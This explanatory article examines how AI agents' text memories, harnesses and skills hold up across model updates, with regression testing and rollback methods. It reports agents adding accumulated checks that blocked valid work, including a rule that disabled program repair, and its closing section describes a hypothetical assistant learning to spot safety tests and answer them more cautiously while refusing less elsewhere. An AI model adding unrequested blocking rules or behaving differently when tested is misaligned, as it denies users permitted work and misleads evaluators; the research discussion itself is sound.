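A memory stored as text does not depend on any model's latent space. If the household robot has written down that a resident wants decaffeinated tea after lunch, a new model can read the note even if its internal vectors are unrelated to the old model's. The residents can read and correct the note too. An agent that stores all its lessons as text can also leave its weights frozen, so learning a new task cannot overwrite the weights an old skill relies on.

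However, a long text memory usually needs a search index, and changing the encoder can break the index even if the text stays intact. A model also has to select what to write down, and later what to rewrite or delete. Experiments from 2026 measured what happens to text memories when the model changes, and when the model stays the same but the text keeps changing.

### Notes written by one model and read by another

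Goyal and Ray exchanged memories between two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. After an upgrade, the old model is the writer of the memory and the new one is its reader. The researchers took the 48 artificial histories from their mixed-index test and stored each one in four formats:

- Raw history is the whole transcript, and the reader processes all of it for every question.
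- Searchable passages are the pieces of transcript from that test, each about 512 characters long.
- Notes are a model's own prose summary of the history, up to 128 kibibytes long.
- Fixed-schema records state each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Both models use the same list of relations.

Notes and records are the only formats that a model has to write, so only they can depend on which model writes them. The table shows how many questions each reader answered correctly.

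| Memory | Reader | Reader's own memory | Other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

To express how well a memory survives the change, Goyal and Ray define

retained performance = (score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with own memory − chance).

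Guessing would score practically zero here because the answers are random codes. Qwen scored 0.339 with Llama's notes and 0.472 with its own, a ratio of about 0.72. Llama scored 0.475 with Qwen's notes and 0.376 with its own, a ratio of about 1.26. The two ratios average close to 1, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that swapping models made no difference.

The scores depended mainly on which model had written the notes. Both readers answered about 47% of the questions when using Qwen's notes and 34% to 38% when using Llama's. In an earlier trial with more space, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more room.

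Qwen scored 13 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own. An operator who replaced Llama with Qwen and kept the old notes would see a smaller drop, from 37.6% to 33.9%. Even this drop is surprising, because Qwen answered 91% of questions correctly from the raw history, compared with Llama's 71%. A mismatch between the two models may explain some of the drop, but most of the difference between the two sets of notes seems to come from what Llama left out.

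#### Where the answers went missing

Goyal and Ray asked the questions again under two easier conditions. In one, they gave the reader exactly the stored items that contained the answer, which removed search errors. In the other, they gave it the original event from the history, which also removed writing errors. The differences between the scores show where each format lost answers, in percentage points below a perfect score:

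| Source of error | Notes | Searchable passages |
|---|---|---|
| Search did not find the item | 3.6 | 36.4 |
| The stored text had lost or damaged the fact | 46.7 | 0.5 |
| Errors that remained with the original event | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Total | 58.4 | 45.0 |

With notes, writing accounts for 80% of the errors and search for 6%. With passages, search accounts for 81%. These are shares of all errors, including those a model makes with its own memory, so they do not show how much of the loss caused by the swap comes from writing or from search. The search was also deliberately simple, and a better one would probably miss fewer passages.

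Rewriting Llama's notes in Qwen's style lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, though it should have helped if Qwen had merely found Llama's style hard to follow. When Llama rewrote Qwen's notes, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, and 46% of the rewrites dropped exact identifiers. This second test covered fewer than half of the intended notes, but both results suggest that the problem is missing content.

#### Repair with and without the original history

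The researchers then tried to repair the inherited notes under three limits on computation. A repair succeeded if the new reader scored at least 90% of what it scored with fresh notes it had written itself. Rewriting the notes without access to the original history failed for all 48 histories in both directions. Llama had already done better with Qwen's original notes than with its own, so rewriting those notes seems to have made them worse.

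With the original history, Qwen rebuilt the notes successfully in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of $0.76 each. Llama succeeded in none, because every attempt reached the output length limit before finishing. Keeping the history is therefore useful only if the new model can process it within its limits. Rebuilding the fixed-schema records reached the 90% target in every case, at almost no cost.

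The fixed-schema results come from a favourable case. Goyal and Ray built the schema from the same fields they had used to generate the histories, so it had a place for every kind of fact in the test. A household robot's schema might have a field for a favourite drink but nowhere to record that the preference applies only after lunch. The records also formed a larger store than the notes, and the readers searched them with a different method. The study tested only one pair of models, each with at most eight billion weights, on scripted histories short enough for both to read in full.

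### Transfer between larger models

Memories also transferred unevenly between two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up answers in Wikipedia. Half of the test questions had no valid answer, for example because they rested on a false premise. The score gave a weight of 0.7 to correct answers to the answerable questions and 0.3 to suitable refusals or requests for clarification.

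Swapping memories between the two models, with four methods of building them, gave eight combinations. In six of these, the model scored higher than it did without memory. The models' own memories also raised the score in six of eight cases. Compared with using a model's own memory, the effect of the swap ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 5.7. As with the notes, the effect depended on the direction of the swap. The largest loss and the largest gain came from the same method. DeepSeek's score fell from 47.9 to 42.9 with Qwen's memory, while Qwen's rose from 38.3 to 44.0 with DeepSeek's.

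Memory transferred less well to new tasks than to new models. When Tan and colleagues built a memory from one set of questions and used it on another, it beat having no memory in only 17 of 32 combinations. Text that a new model can read may still contain advice that does not suit its new tasks.

A weaker model can also benefit from text written by a stronger one. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, kept a model with four billion weights frozen and updated only its harness (the prompts, memories, tools, skill files and rules around it). The small model averaged 35.1% across four tasks when it wrote the updates itself, and 45.8% when a model with 27 billion weights wrote them. It took about the same time per example in both cases. An upgrade can therefore be a good time to have the stronger model rewrite the memory, provided that the original records still exist.

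### How an agent can forget with frozen weights

Freezing the weights prevents changes in how a model responds to a given input, but the harness supplies much of that input. If the agent keeps changing its notes, skill files or instructions, the model may fail at a task it used to do well because its input has changed.

Yu and colleagues studied agents that improve themselves by changing their workflows, skills, weights or memory. They call the loss of earlier abilities "capability erosion". In the workflow experiment, an agent handled simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent's first workflow suited simple requests. A language model then rewrote its steps and prompts to correct failures on complex ones.

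These rewrites added more and more checks. A check can stop a bad intermediate result from spoiling a long task, but the accumulated checks also rejected unusual actions that were valid, and some ended requests early. Together, these individually reasonable corrections made the agent worse at routine work.

The remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution, adds a second goal to each update. If R is the part of the agent that can change and R_old is its previous version, the update should minimise

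L_new(R) + λ · Ω(R, R_old),

where L_new is the loss on the new tasks, Ω measures how much the update disturbs what the old tasks need, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When R is the weights, Ω is the EWC penalty on changing important weights. Text needs other methods. For workflows, the researchers gave the rewriting model a list of goals, output rules and precautions from the old version. For skill files, they merged similar entries to save space and protected useful ones from deletion. For notes, they protected entries that had repeatedly led to success.

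| What the agent changed | Old tasks tested | Ordinary updates | With preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, GPT-5.1 | Simple customer requests | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills, GPT-4o mini | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights, Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Notes, two models | Three kinds of mathematics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

The table's scores were all measured after the updates, so the gap between 41.8% and 52.8% shows the benefit of preservation, not how much the agent had forgotten. The gap corresponds to eight of 68 simple requests. Preservation did not hold back new learning in this test, since the agent also scored higher on complex requests with it (33.4%) than without it (23.9%).

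In the notes experiment, which kept the model frozen, accuracy on old tasks fell from 83.9% before the new tasks to 81.6% after ordinary updates to the notes, and to 83.3% after updates with preservation. This is direct evidence of forgetting without a weight update, but the drop was small. Yu and colleagues' explanation, based on the curvature of the loss on old tasks, can only be an analogy here, because it assumes that the agent can change by arbitrarily small amounts, whereas an edit to a note adds or removes whole words.

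### Lessons that get worse as the agent rewrites them

Many agents turn records of past attempts into general lessons and revise these lessons as new experience arrives, a process called consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested consolidation in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule for changing a coloured grid. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They then gave the model the correct solutions and had it write and revise lessons about the same puzzles, one at a time.

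After ten rounds, accuracy on the 19 puzzles had fallen to 52.6%. (The abstract gives 54% as the share of failures, but the detailed results show 54% is roughly the share of successes.) When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles together, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds. The correct solutions were available in both cases, so poor experience cannot explain the difference.

Choosing puzzles that the model has already solved somewhat inflates its score without memory. In a larger repetition that gives a fairer comparison, attempts on 33 puzzles succeeded 58.5% of the time without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The drop between the first pass and the tenth does not depend on how the researchers chose the puzzles.

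#### How a lesson loses its meaning

Each revision can remove a detail that made the lesson useful. *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the study, gives an example from a puzzle about recolouring the largest object. The first version of the lesson mentioned "max size". After 50 rounds, it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver could no longer tell what to measure. Similarly, a household robot might shorten "decaffeinated tea after lunch" to "prefers decaffeinated drinks" and then wrongly serve decaffeinated coffee at breakfast.

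Lessons can also become too broad or mix different tasks. In a simulated science laboratory, one lesson was to use a heat source to change a substance's state, although many of these tasks required cooling. In the puzzles, an agent that had to consolidate at every step often combined solutions that followed different rules. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually stored examples of all six puzzle types, but this took 568 examples.

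Zhang and colleagues tried to find the harmful part of the process by limiting what GPT-5.4 could do during an update:

| Update method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

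The researchers describe rewriting as the most damaging single step, but in these figures, banning edits and deletions gained 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. Mistakes in earlier lessons may therefore do much of their harm by influencing later ones. Even the best way of writing lessons scored below the raw records, which suggests that the first summary loses useful information.

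#### When an agent manages its own memory

More capable models did not avoid the problem. In another experiment, coding agents could inspect, revise or delete anything in their memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28% without memory, peaked at 40% and ended at 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, so it still did better with memory than without. Measuring from the peak of a noisy curve exaggerates a decline, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also ended ten points below their scores without memory.

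Agents that could choose between keeping raw records, deleting them and consolidating them mostly kept them. They generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to consolidate every time. But on a set of tasks with simulated phone apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74% of the time with lessons from one consolidation method and at most 70% with raw records. Zhang and colleagues accept that an agent cannot keep adding raw records to its context forever. They recommend keeping the records as evidence and writing lessons selectively, instead of after every task.

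### Facts that have changed

A text memory also has to be updated when facts change. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested this with 78 questions about facts that changed during a conversation, such as where someone lives. The agent read the conversation one session at a time, kept notes of at most 300 characters, and could not go back to earlier sessions. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly when given the full conversation and 77% from its notes. It got 13 questions wrong only when using its notes, and one wrong only when given the full conversation.

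The notes may have been too short, since 300 characters is only about fifty words. Patel tested this on 25 questions with a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini. When the conversation grew from about two sessions to 48, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Allowing notes 24 times as long left accuracy at 28%, because four answers improved and four got worse. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate benefit from longer notes. The extra sessions were also about other topics, so the test shows the effect of a longer conversation, not of more frequent changes.

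In many of the errors, the fact was missing. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. No matching test used facts that stayed the same, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the facts changing and how much from ordinary omissions. Training can improve the note-taking. In a single run, reinforcement learning on artificial conversations raised the score of a model with three billion weights from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78. But this training changes the model's weights, which brings back the risk that freezing them was meant to avoid.

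An agent could keep both the old and the new value and mark which one is current, but how it presents them to the model matters. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports 79 correct answers out of 81 with a history of changes in ordinary prose, and 72 with structured records that had explicit versions. The structured system also showed the model outdated values when it was answering. Fixed-schema records that transfer well between models may therefore still handle changing facts badly.

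Deleting every outdated value would prevent this confusion, but an old value can become useful again, as it did when the illness returned in Wang and Srivastava's simulated households.

### When one rule disables an old skill

The harness can also contain program code that controls what the agent may do, and a small change to that code can have a much larger effect than a poor note. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) let a coding agent improve its own harness while its model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, stayed frozen. The agent's three kinds of task were repairing faults, writing tests that expose faults, and adding features.

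One method of improving the harness raised the agent's score on 50 repair tasks from 82.0% with the original harness to 94.0%. After five more rounds on tasks that involved adding features, the repair score fell to 32.0%. When those five rounds were on writing tests instead, the agent lost 98% of its repair score, and with a second method it lost all of it.

While learning to write tests, the agent added a check that rejected any submission with changes outside the test files. This made sense for the new task, but repairing a program requires changing the program itself. Adding this check alone to the best repair harness cut its score from 96.0% to zero. Adding instead the workflow rules learned from feature tasks, which also blocked some network commands, cut it to 66.0%. Conflicting checks of various kinds explained 87% of the tasks that the agent had solved before and now failed.

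The model's weights were unchanged, so it had not lost the ability to repair programs. Removing the rule should therefore restore the skill, although Zhao and colleagues tested only the effect of adding it. The improvement methods also used only results on the new tasks, so nothing in the procedure rewarded the agent for keeping old skills.

In an early run, the agent learned to apply the rule only when someone asked for tests, but it recognised those tasks by a fixed phrase they all shared. When the researchers varied the wording, the agent no longer made the distinction.

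Some edits are mistakes. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an agent whose saved versions all ran the same 80 tasks. One version had a fault in the code that assembles messages for the model, and many tasks failed at once. The final version was still better than the first, so comparing only those two would have missed the failure. The researchers do not class it as ordinary forgetting, because it was caused by a broken component rather than a conflict between old and new tasks.

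#### Testing a change before accepting it

Kang and colleagues call the loss of earlier behaviour through such updates harness-level forgetting. Their system proposes a new version of the harness but keeps using the old one until the new version passes a check. It stores test cases from earlier tasks and counts those that the current harness solves and the proposed one fails. If this count is D, the system accepts the proposal only if

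- performance on the current task improves by at least a set amount,
- D is no larger than a limit B, and
- the new harness produces valid outputs and actions.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, a frozen model with nine billion weights learned six kinds of task in turn. Success on earlier tasks fell from its best level by an average of 10.94 points without a limit on D, and by 2.64 points with the limit B set to zero. The final average across all tasks was almost the same, at 62.98% without the limit and 61.74% with it, because the less restricted agent had learned more on some tasks and forgotten more on others.

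A limit of zero is not always the best choice. In a sequence of four question-answering tasks, the system stored 80 test cases from each earlier task:

| Old test cases an update may lose | Final average | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 points |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 points |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 points |

Allowing one lost case gave the best final result, probably because a limit of zero rejected some useful changes. The agent still forgot some things under the zero limit, because the stored cases cover only part of what it can do.

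### What text prevents and what it moves elsewhere

Storing memory as text avoids the mismatch between latent spaces for anything the model reads directly. Freezing the weights prevents training from overwriting a skill while the developers keep the same model. But the agent's memory then depends on the model that writes the notes, the search that finds them and the rules for using them, and any of these can fail even if the weights don't change.

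Faults in text are easier to isolate than faults in a network's weights. A developer can compare two versions of a file, find the rule that blocks repairs and delete it without losing the other lessons. Restoring an earlier checkpoint of a network removes the good changes along with the bad ones. But a developer can restore missing information to a file only if it still exists somewhere. If Llama left a fact out of its notes and the operator has deleted the history, Qwen cannot put it back.

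Keeping the history creates a privacy risk, especially in a home, where the robot's raw records may show when residents sleep, who visits and what medicine they take. Goyal and Ray recommend an encrypted copy with limited access and a fixed schedule for deletion. Only the notes remain after the deletion date, so the operator would have to check them against the history before then.

Some skills cannot be stored as text. The robot can read in a note which cupboard the mugs belong in, or that it should hold the new ones by the handle. But if its network cannot produce the finger movements that an unusual handle requires, rewording the note will not help, and the developers have to train the weights.

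## How can an update be checked for lost skills and broken memories?

Developers often judge an update by the average score on a set of test tasks, but this average does not show whether the agent can still do the tasks it could do before. Suppose the household robot's old version completes 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new version completes 830. The average has risen by three percentage points, but the new version may fail at 60 tasks that the old one completed and complete 90 that the old one failed.

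Each of the 60 lost tasks is a negative flip, a task the old version did correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is their share of all N tasks:

NFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[old version right on task i, new version wrong on task i]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, so the rate here is 60/1,000 = 6%. The 90 newly solved tasks are positive flips, a rate of 9%, so the average rises by 9% − 6% = 3 percentage points. An update that solved 30 new tasks and lost none would raise the average by the same amount.

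Some studies divide the flips by a different total. The same 60 flips are 7.5% of the old version's 800 successes and 35% of the new version's 170 errors. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls the second figure the negative flip impact.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. It is the share of images that the old model classifies correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause about 5.2% negative flips. To reduce these flips, they trained new networks to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. In a test with a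 smaller network, this cut the rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed at about 30%.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reported negative flips in language tasks, even after very slight changes in training. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple trained a small adapter to make an updated large language model more compatible with its old version. The adapted model learns to match the new version on tokens it already predicts correctly and the old version on the rest. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The researchers also argue for counting changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

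### What recent updates lost

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) found very different rates of negative flips in recent updates. Models judged how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, with human grades as the correct answers. The instructions stayed the same across each update. Negative flips made up 2.3% of judgments in the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, 6.7% from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and 28.0% from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. (The paper describes these as shares of previously correct judgments, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all judgments.) In the Llama update, 6.7% of judgments went from correct to wrong even though accuracy rose from about 23% to 36% on one set of queries and from 24% to 41% on another.

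The flip rate also depended on the prompt. With a more structured prompt, which made the model score each passage against a list of questions, the rate for the GPT update fell to 11.5%. For an update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the same change raised the rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. Developers therefore need to test a new model with the prompts their agent uses.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of open models with seven to nine billion weights. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but the new versions also lost some skills. On one programming test, the old versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, and each new version failed 17 to 40 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 named the howler monkey.

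The test set has to include tasks that were easy for the old version, because rechecking only the answers the old model was unsure about is not a reliable way to find the flips. This method worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions but much less well for mathematics, and for some programming updates it was no better than chance.

### Telling a lost skill from bad luck

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a test and then fail it with nothing changed (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). If the old robot had an 80% chance of success on every task, two runs would show negative flips on about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of tasks. If it always completed the same 800 tasks, two runs would show none. Developers can measure how many flips come from chance alone by running the old version twice before they compare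 it with the new one.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of model versions the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But in both pairs, accuracy on roughly one question in ten fell by more than the estimated measurement error.

The evidence that these were real losses is mixed. For Qwen, 254 questions got worse, but randomly shuffling the version labels could produce up to 299. For Llama, the paper gives a count of 270 but also a percentage that implies 206. Only the count of 270 exceeds the 229 that shuffling could produce. The evidence against relying on single runs is clearer. With one run per version, Cacioli would have missed 42% of the Llama questions whose success rate had changed, and a quarter of the apparent changes would have been noise.

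Multiple-choice tests add lucky guesses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many flips to expect from guessing on questions with k options:

F_chance = (1 − a_old)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_new),

where a_old and a_new are the two accuracies. If the 1,000 tasks were questions with four options, this would give 0.2/3 × 0.17 = 1.1%, or 11 of the 60 flips. The formula assumes that the new version is no more likely to fail on a question the old one guessed than on any other. If both versions guess at the same hard questions, luck could explain more than 40 of the 60. With this correction, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training, and larger models generally forgot less.

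For agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) counts a drop as a regression only if it is statistically significant, which takes many runs to establish. If the robot puts a mug away in nine of ten attempts before an update and five of ten after it, Fisher's exact test gives a 14% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Testers can instead group related tasks into what *CASPER* (2026) calls slices, which are more specific than an overall average and less noisy than single tasks. If success on a slice of 50 mug tasks fell from 45 to 35, that probability would be about 2%.

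Developers can also turn past failures into repeatable tests. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record the parts of an agent's run that could differ next time, such as the model's answers and the results from its tools. Developers can then replay some of these parts and run the others live. In trials with six recorded failures and simulated model answers, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on corrected code. To test a weight update, developers have to run the new model live, and the recorded tool results are useful only as long as it takes the same actions as the old one.

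### Tests for stored memories

Skill tests can miss a broken memory because most tasks do not require the agent to look up anything old. A simple first check is to store a fixed set of texts and pictures with their embeddings and re-embed them after every update. If the encoder has not changed, the cosine similarity between each item's old and new embeddings should be almost exactly 1. Goyal and Ray used a threshold of 0.999 to confirm that their two encoders differed, and their two versions of bge-large had a similarity of 0.904.

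If the encoder has changed, developers can estimate the effect on searches from a sample:

1. They choose 1,000 stored items, including many that resemble each other, and write 100 questions about them.
2. They embed all the items and questions with the new encoder.
3. For each question, they find the ten nearest items among the new vectors and the ten nearest among the old ones, using the same question vector for both.
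4. They count how many items appear in both lists.

If only four of ten match on average, the old index is no longer reliable. A high overlap is weaker evidence that the index still works, because a small sample has fewer near-identical items to confuse than the full memory. The old index and the new encoder can also return the same wrong record, so some questions should have a known answer.

The best test questions can be answered only from old memories. A new model could guess that mugs belong in a cupboard, but not the number on a parcel label that the robot saw in March. The random codes in Goyal and Ray's histories serve the same purpose. Before their main experiment, Goyal and Ray checked that scores collapsed when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and fell further as they corrupted more of it. These checks uncovered four faults in their test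 program. Developers can also add similar questions about events since the update. If the robot answers those but fails on the old ones, a likely cause is a mismatch between the new encoder and the old vectors.

Goyal and Ray's method of supplying the right record, and then the original event, can also help to trace a single wrong answer:

| Normal search | Right record supplied | Original event supplied | Likely fault |
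|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The search missed the record |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The record lost or garbled the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model cannot use the evidence, or the question is too hard |

The method did not suit their fixed-schema records, because the models read isolated records less well than records they reached in the usual way.

#### A check with twenty questions

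A full memory test takes time, so Goyal and Ray examined whether 20 fixed questions could predict an agent's accuracy on the other 140. The prediction was off by an average of 9.5 percentage points for new histories and 10 points for a new pair of models. For a memory format not used to calibrate the check, the average error was 12 points, and the check overestimated accuracy by about three points.

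Much of this error probably comes from the small number of questions. If an agent's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 20 questions will be off by about nine points on average. Using four times as many questions would halve this part of the error. Goyal and Ray recommend the short check for ranking possible migrations and stopping obviously bad ones, and a full evaluation before approving an update. The short check could reveal that a new encoder finds almost nothing in an old index, but it could easily miss a loss of five points.

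### Releasing an update in stages

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that covers important tasks and past failures. Developers run these tests whenever the model, prompts, search method or main documents change, then accept the new version or return to the old one.

Operators also need to know which version produced each stored item. A vector's label should identify the encoder, and a note's label should identify the model and prompt that wrote it. Goyal and Ray suggest also recording the schema, how the system split the text into passages, and the index settings. With these labels, a search program can avoid comparing vectors from different encoders, and an operator can find everything that a faulty version wrote. If the encoder changes, the operator should build and test a complete second index before switching to it.

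In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and expands it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose users request 100,000 tasks a day and 1% of them go to the new version. A fall in success from 90% to 88% in those 1,000 tasks is about twice the normal random variation (one standard error), so the operator could barely detect it after a day. But if only 50 of the tasks depend on old memories, even a ten-point drop in their success rate could be hard to distinguish from chance. The operator should therefore track memory tasks separately and include users with long histories in the first stage. Each user should also stay on one version, so that two models do not both rewrite the same notes.

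Some requests could still go to the old version after the release. Sheng and Lu tested this by sending the old version the 10% of questions that seemed most likely to flip. In one mathematics test, this caught 40% of the negative flips. But the old version got some of these questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

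#### What happens to new memories after a rollback

If an update turns out badly, the operator can roll back to the old version. In the opening example, this would recover the 60 lost tasks but give up the 90 new ones. Yu and colleagues found that returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 caused negative flips in 21.8% of judgments, more than three times the rate for the upgrade.

An agent's memory keeps changing after an update, which complicates a rollback. Suppose the household robot receives an update on Monday and the operator rolls it back on Thursday. By then, the robot has stored 300 sightings with the new encoder, and a resident has asked for a different tea. If the operator restores a full copy from before the update, the robot loses both the sightings and the request. If the operator restores only the weights, the old encoder has to search 300 vectors from a different latent space.

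| What the new version left behind | Problem after the rollback | How to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| New vectors | They do not match the old encoder's questions | Embed every new item with both encoders during the trial |
| New notes | The old model may use them less well | Test the old model on notes written by the new one |
| Edited or deleted notes | The earlier wording is missing | Keep a copy from before the update and a log of changes |
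| Running state | The old weights may misread it | Keep the recent text or images and recompute the state |
| Skills learned in the weights | The old weights lack them | Keep the training examples, so that the old version can learn them again |

Embedding each sighting twice takes little extra computation and lets the old search work immediately. Notes, however, can transfer well in one direction and badly in the other, so a successful test of the new model on old notes does not show that the old model can use new ones. The operator could restore Monday's notes and have the old model write fresh ones from the raw records of the three days. This requires keeping those records at least until the trial ends.

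A rollback cannot undo what the agent has already done, such as sending a message or throwing away a box. The log should therefore also include the agent's actions, so that somebody can check them for mistakes.

### A production fault that looked like a worse model

In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explained why some users had found that Claude's answers were getting worse. After investigating for about a month, the company traced their reports to three changes: a different default for how much the model reasons before answering, a caching optimisation that dropped earlier reasoning, and an instruction meant to shorten answers. The changes affected the coding agent Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, which lets other programs call the model directly. Anthropic had resolved all three problems by April 20.

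None of these changed the model's weights. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning may forget why it chose an approach, and a user could mistake this for damage from a model update. Restoring older weights would not have corrected the caching fault. To find the cause, developers can rerun the same task while changing one component at a time: the weights, the instructions, the cache or the stored memory.

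Outside researchers have also measured changes in a live product. Cacioli cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

Companies that rely on another company's model may not know when it changes. *AgentAssay* illustrates this with an imagined customer-support agent that sends 93% of requests to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. A daily test with 100 fixed requests would reveal a drop that large, since chance alone would rarely move the score by more than about five points.

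### Do safety evaluations expire?

A safety evaluation tests one version of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if the model keeps learning after release, the evaluation gradually stops describing the system people use.

The Initiative describes how this could happen, without any attacker, to its imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Security researchers discuss software weaknesses with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting those weaknesses. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason, so training on their satisfaction teaches CodeBot to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a safety test and answer them more cautiously.

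Developers can limit how far the model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and test it again once it reaches that limit. The number of updates is a poor measure of this change, because ten training examples were enough to remove a Llama 2 model's resistance to harmful requests. Comparing the current and tested versions' answers to a fixed set of prompts, including dangerous requests, would detect such a change more directly. The comparison should always be with the last fully evaluated version. If developers compared each version only with the one before and accepted 1% negative flips each time, twenty updates could lose up to 20% of the original successes.

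Retesting at fixed intervals is simpler, but the model may change faster than evaluators can test it. If a full evaluation took two days and the weights changed every five hours, the model would receive nine updates before the results were ready. Developers could run a short automatic test on every update and save the full evaluation for larger changes. The Initiative also suggests keeping logs of what the model learned, which would help investigators after an incident. It further suggests continuous certification, in which regulators monitor the model's behaviour as it changes.

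Frequent testing could teach a model that learns from every conversation to pass the tests without making it safer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. The model might still learn from similar conversations with ordinary users how to recognise tests. The Initiative therefore proposes also monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that current tools cannot yet track these mechanisms reliably as a model learns.

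The argument applies most strongly to continuous learning, which the Initiative did not expect soon at scale in the most advanced models. Developers who release separate versions can evaluate each one before release. The Initiative treats stored memory as a different and easier problem because someone can delete a harmful document. However, even when an agent's weights are frozen, its notes and rules affect what it does, and a test with an empty memory does not cover an agent that has been adding notes and rules for six months. Evaluators could cover such agents by testing copies with long, realistic histories.
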